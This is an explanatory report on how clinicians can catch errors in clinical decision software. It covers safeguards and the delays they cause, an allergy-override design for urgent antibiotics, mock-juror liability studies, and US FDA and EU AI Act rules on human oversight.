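Most decision software leaves the final decision to a clinician, whose job includes catching the software's mistakes. To catch them, the clinician needs information that did not come from the software, time to use it, the skill to judge the advice, and the freedom to disagree. These four conditions are not an official standard, but they help sort the evidence, and earlier cases show what happens without them. An outreach team that phones a ward about a high warning score knows nothing beyond what the nurse who entered the measurements already knows. Lyell's students had a drug reference and no time limit but little experience of prescribing. A junior doctor who enters a senior doctor's prescription may have little freedom to change it.

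A check fails if any one condition is missing. In an invented example, software gives wrong advice in 100 cases. The doctor checks 60 of them, recognises the mistake in 36 and feels able to go against the advice in 29. If a course persuades her to check 90 and the other rates stay the same, she will correct about 43. But if her corrected orders can't proceed without a pharmacist and she can't reach one, she will correct none.

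Checking also takes time. A ten-minute delay to review an interaction alert matters little for a cholesterol tablet, but it can harm a patient with sepsis who needs an antibiotic. A hospital therefore has to weigh the errors a safeguard prevents against the delay it causes.

### Common safeguards and the time they take

| Safeguard | Condition it could help with | Delay to urgent treatment |
|---|---|---|
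| Recording one's own judgement first | Independent information | None if the order itself is the record, more for a full second reading |
| Showing uncertainty | Time, by steering it to doubtful advice | Very little |
| Linking to sources | Independent information | Only when the clinician opens the link |
| Explaining the output | Skill | The time it takes to read |
| Training | Skill | None at the bedside |
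| A second reader | Information and skill | Possibly long, unless treatment starts first |
| Auditing cases where the software was silent | None at the time of the decision | None |

A doctor who records her own judgement before seeing the advice can compare the two, but recording it tells her nothing new about the patient. It also protects her only partly. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted.

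Recording a clinician's judgement before she sees the computer's output adds no delay if her usual work already produces the record. When an interaction alert appears after a doctor has chosen a drug, for example, her order already records her judgement. A radiologist who reads every scan both before and after seeing the AI's output needs more time. If this added two minutes per scan (an invented figure), 40 scans would add 80 minutes to her shift, which could delay the diagnosis of a patient with a bleed at the end of the list. She can avoid some of the delay by reporting urgent findings from her first reading without waiting for the AI.

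Showing uncertainty takes less time. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that software show clinicians relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. For example, a warning score might come with a note that the breathing rate was measured six hours ago. The FDA bases its recommendations on its experience of evaluating products, not on trials. Clinicians missed more true cases in the experiment with a program that withheld doubtful output, so a program should probably display "uncertain" instead of nothing when its output is doubtful.

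Suppose a program is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and labels 20 cases uncertain, including seven of the wrong ones. At two minutes per check, a doctor who checks only those 20 spends 40 minutes, instead of 200 for all 100, and reviews seven of the 10 errors. The other three become more dangerous because they are among the 80 answers that look certain, which she doesn't check.

The FDA also wants interaction alerts to link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source, such as the DailyMed collection of drug labels. However, the students in Lyell's study often didn't open the links they were given. A source cited by a language model is also less independent than it looks, because the model chose it. A doctor who reads only the passage the model selected may miss an exception elsewhere in the same source.

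Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing, and they lengthen the text that a doctor has to read before acting.

Training takes no time at the bedside, but the evidence that it works is weak. Flawed advice misled physicians even after a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and Lyell's students skipped many checks even though they were told to check every alert. Practice on a tool's own past mistakes, such as the misreading of "FGC" by the model in Nairobi, might help more because it shows clinicians where to look.

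A second reader helps most when she forms her own view before seeing anyone else's. Suppose each of two readers misses 20 of 100 abnormalities. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only four. If the second reader sees which scans the first marked "normal" and looks properly at only half of those, both miss 12. A second opinion also has to change the patient's care, and in Aklilu's kidney trial ward staff did not act on most of the recommendations. The second reader may be hard to reach at night, so a hospital that requires a second review for urgent drugs should allow the first dose before that review.

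None of these measures helps much when the software misses a problem and raises no alert. To find such errors, someone has to check what happened to patients who had no alert. A hospital can start with patients who got worse, as in the review of heart tracings labelled "normal", but that misses patients whose illness nobody ever diagnosed. A random sample of cases without an alert can catch those too. If a share *r* of these cases are misses, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. An auditor who finds no misses in 300 cases can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Penda Health could check its green ticks this way. An audit doesn't delay anyone's treatment, though it comes too late to help the patients whose records it covers.

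### An antibiotic order at two in the morning

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia gets worse overnight. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders an antibiotic from the penicillin family. The program stops the order because her record lists a penicillin allergy, with no description of the reaction.

The doctor can ask the patient or her daughter for information that the software lacks. If the daughter remembers an upset stomach, that was a side effect and the order can go ahead. If she remembers that her mother's throat swelled, the warning is right and the patient needs a different antibiotic at once. If nobody knows, a different antibiotic is still the sensible choice. The doctor has the skill to tell these cases apart and can spare a minute to ask, though not an hour. Whether she is free to act on the answer depends on the program.

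An override for this situation could work as follows:

1. The warning shows the recorded allergy, when someone entered it and the words "reaction not recorded", so the doctor knows what to ask.
2. The window offers the original drug and a suitable antibiotic from another family, with the dose filled in. If the doctor cancels both, "antibiotic not yet ordered" stays on the screen.
3. To give the original drug, the doctor taps one reason: the reaction wasn't an allergy, the patient has taken the drug safely since, or the need outweighs the risk.
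4. The first dose goes ahead, and the pharmacist receives the order and the reason and reviews both before the second dose.
5. The program stores the reason, the doctor's name and the times of the first attempt, the final order and the first dose.

The second step matters because a doctor can obey a correct warning and still leave the patient without treatment, as happened in Strom's hard-stop trial. The times in the last step would show how long the warning delayed treatment. If the allergy entry turns out to be wrong, staff should also correct it so that the next doctor doesn't get the same false warning.

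Some warnings deserve a stricter rule. Let *q* be the share of stopped orders that would really harm the patient, *c* the extra share of those that a compulsory phone call would prevent, *H* the harm from such an order and *D* the harm that the delay does to a patient who needs the drug. The call is worthwhile if

*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

If one stopped order in ten is harmful and the call prevents half of those, *H* must be more than 18 times *D* for the call to do more good than harm. A routine prescription easily meets this condition because an hour's wait does almost no harm. In suspected sepsis, *D* is much larger, so the same warning might require a call in a clinic but only a stated reason in an emergency department. A record of throat swelling raises *q* and *H* and could justify the call in both settings.

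The design is untested as a whole, and its weak point is that a doctor can give a reason with a single tap. A doctor who has seen many allergy warnings may tap "taken safely since" without asking anyone, so someone has to compare a sample of the reasons with the patients' notes. The hospital should fix the warning if the reasons are mostly true and change the override if they are mostly invented.

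### Blame for disagreeing with an AI

A doctor who is free to override the software may still fear a lawsuit if she turns out to be wrong. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 people who acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who found no bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had flagged as abnormal. In one version he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of the mock jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues published the experiment in 2026 as *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*.

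If the two groups were about the same size, the gap of roughly 22 points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the order of work probably affected blame. Two readings gave limited protection, though, since more than half of the jurors still found a breach. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

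The experiment measured how much jurors blamed the radiologist, not how accurate the readings were. A careful second reading and a four-second glance could look the same in the file, and jurors might give the radiologist credit for either. Bernstein told AJMC that two readings would likely take longer but reduce liability when the radiologist misses something.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers asked participants, 652 in one group and 682 in the other, to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, in cases with and without an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports Bernstein's warning that missing what an AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors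 judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned the AI's error rates. That is reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a flag from a program with many false alarms has not necessarily been careless.

Lawsuits also overrepresent the cases in which a clinician was wrong to disagree with an AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for a bleed, and 20 of them show one. The radiologist correctly dismisses 78 of the 80 false alarms but also dismisses two real bleeds. Only those two can lead to a claim for a missed bleed, so a jury never hears about the 78. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another test after every flag. Doing so would get some patients treated sooner, but many would have tests they didn't need.

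The same fear of being sued could lead a doctor to withhold a drug when the computer warns against it. This is an inference, because the mock-juror studies covered only missed abnormalities on scans. A doctor who gives penicillin despite an allergy warning can easily imagine a trial if the patient reacts, whereas harm from a late antibiotic is harder to trace to one decision. A recorded reason for overriding the warning, such as "Daughter reports stomach upset only, 2:05", is better evidence of a careful decision than a dismissed warning with no explanation, as long as the reason is true.

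### What US rules require

In the United States, much decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device on the condition that a clinician can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets four criteria for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so image readers are still regulated as devices. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of the advice independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

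In nonbinding guidance on these criteria, the FDA says that urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore doesn't exempt software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 conference paper on aeronautics. Later evidence from medicine is less clear. Under a ten-second limit, pathologists in Rosbach's study moved closer to the AI's estimate but did not abandon correct answers more often. The FDA's rule still makes sense, because a doctor with no time can't check the advice, whether or not she tends to trust computers.

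The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, reissued it on 29 January, and in September still listed the January guidance as final. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the revision with the 2022 version. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Now it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples of such software include some risk scores. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate.

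The revision also moved automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. One passage in the 6 January version still excluded urgent decisions under the third, perhaps by oversight. Faruq and Deoras, two FDA officials, confirm in their slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes no practical difference, because software that fails either criterion is a device.

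Under the FDA's examples, the programs used in treating the woman with pneumonia would fall into three groups. An alarm that detects sepsis from her record is a device. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic from her symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics is one the FDA doesn't intend to regulate. A drug-allergy warning is exempt if the doctor can review its basis, even though this was the program that delayed her treatment. The guidance also requires that exempt software not "replace or direct" the clinician's judgement. A hard stop arguably does so, but the examples of allergy warnings don't address hard stops.

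Makers of exempt software should describe in plain language what data it uses, how they developed it and how well it performed in studies. Gonzalez and Newberger read the revision as asking for less detail than before, and the FDA now advises makers to put the most important information first. A busy doctor is more likely to read a shorter explanation but has less information to test. The larger weakness is that the legal criterion is based on whether the maker intends clinicians to be able to check the software. The FDA says some developers may need to test how people use the product, but a maker can meet the criterion without measuring how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

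### What EU rules require

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. The overseers must also be able to stop the system or override its decision, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

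Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if it falls under the EU's device laws and needs an assessment by an outside body, as the great majority do. A general chatbot that no one sells as a medical device doesn't become high-risk this way, even if doctors use it for medical questions.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2027, but the law firm Cobalt confirms that an amendment, in effect since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. They may also be weakened. Taylor Wessing notes that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device laws the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

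Awareness is a modest aim, since the warning to Lyell's students achieved little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on makers leaves out causes in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. A maker can warn a hospital about automation bias, but the hospital decides whether one doctor covers 20 patients or 60 at night. The paper also argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. It is easier for an inspector to read a device's instructions than to tell whether a doctor kept them in mind during a night shift.

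### Whether human review is enough

The main argument for human review is that clinicians can get information the software lacks. A nurse can notice that a patient is struggling to breathe while his warning score is near zero, and a doctor can ask about an allergy that the record barely describes. If software misses 10% of cases and a doctor misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 2%. Review also keeps one identifiable person responsible for the decision. Experiments may understate its value because most give the clinician the same written case as the software, which removes her advantage.

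Chanda's results show both how much review could achieve and how much of that it can lose. They cover 736 decisions:

| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---:|
| Physicians alone | 521 (71%) |
| The AI alone | 644 (88%) |
| Physicians after seeing the AI's answer | 608 (83%) |
| A perfect judge choosing between the two first answers | 692 (94%) |

If the physicians had always chosen the better of their own first answer and the AI's, their review would have added 48 right decisions to the AI's 644. In fact, they corrected only 31 of the AI's wrong answers and rejected 67 of its right ones. The physician's first answer and the AI's were also both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. Questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for physicians too, so physicians are least able to help where the AI is most often wrong.

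These figures count against the assumption that adding a clinician always makes advice safer. An expert quoted by IAPP complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea". The figures don't justify letting the AI decide alone, however, because the choice of questions favoured the system and the physicians had no patient to examine.

A clinician's review is a reasonable main safeguard when the clinician has seen the patient, understands the problem and has a few minutes to decide, as with a new blood pressure drug. It is a poor safeguard for an alarm that leaves seconds to decide, so the software behind such an alarm has to be accurate before anyone uses it. Review is weakest when the software misses a patient altogether, because a ward doctor can question an alert but can't recheck all 865 patients who had none. The hospital has to audit a sample of those patients.
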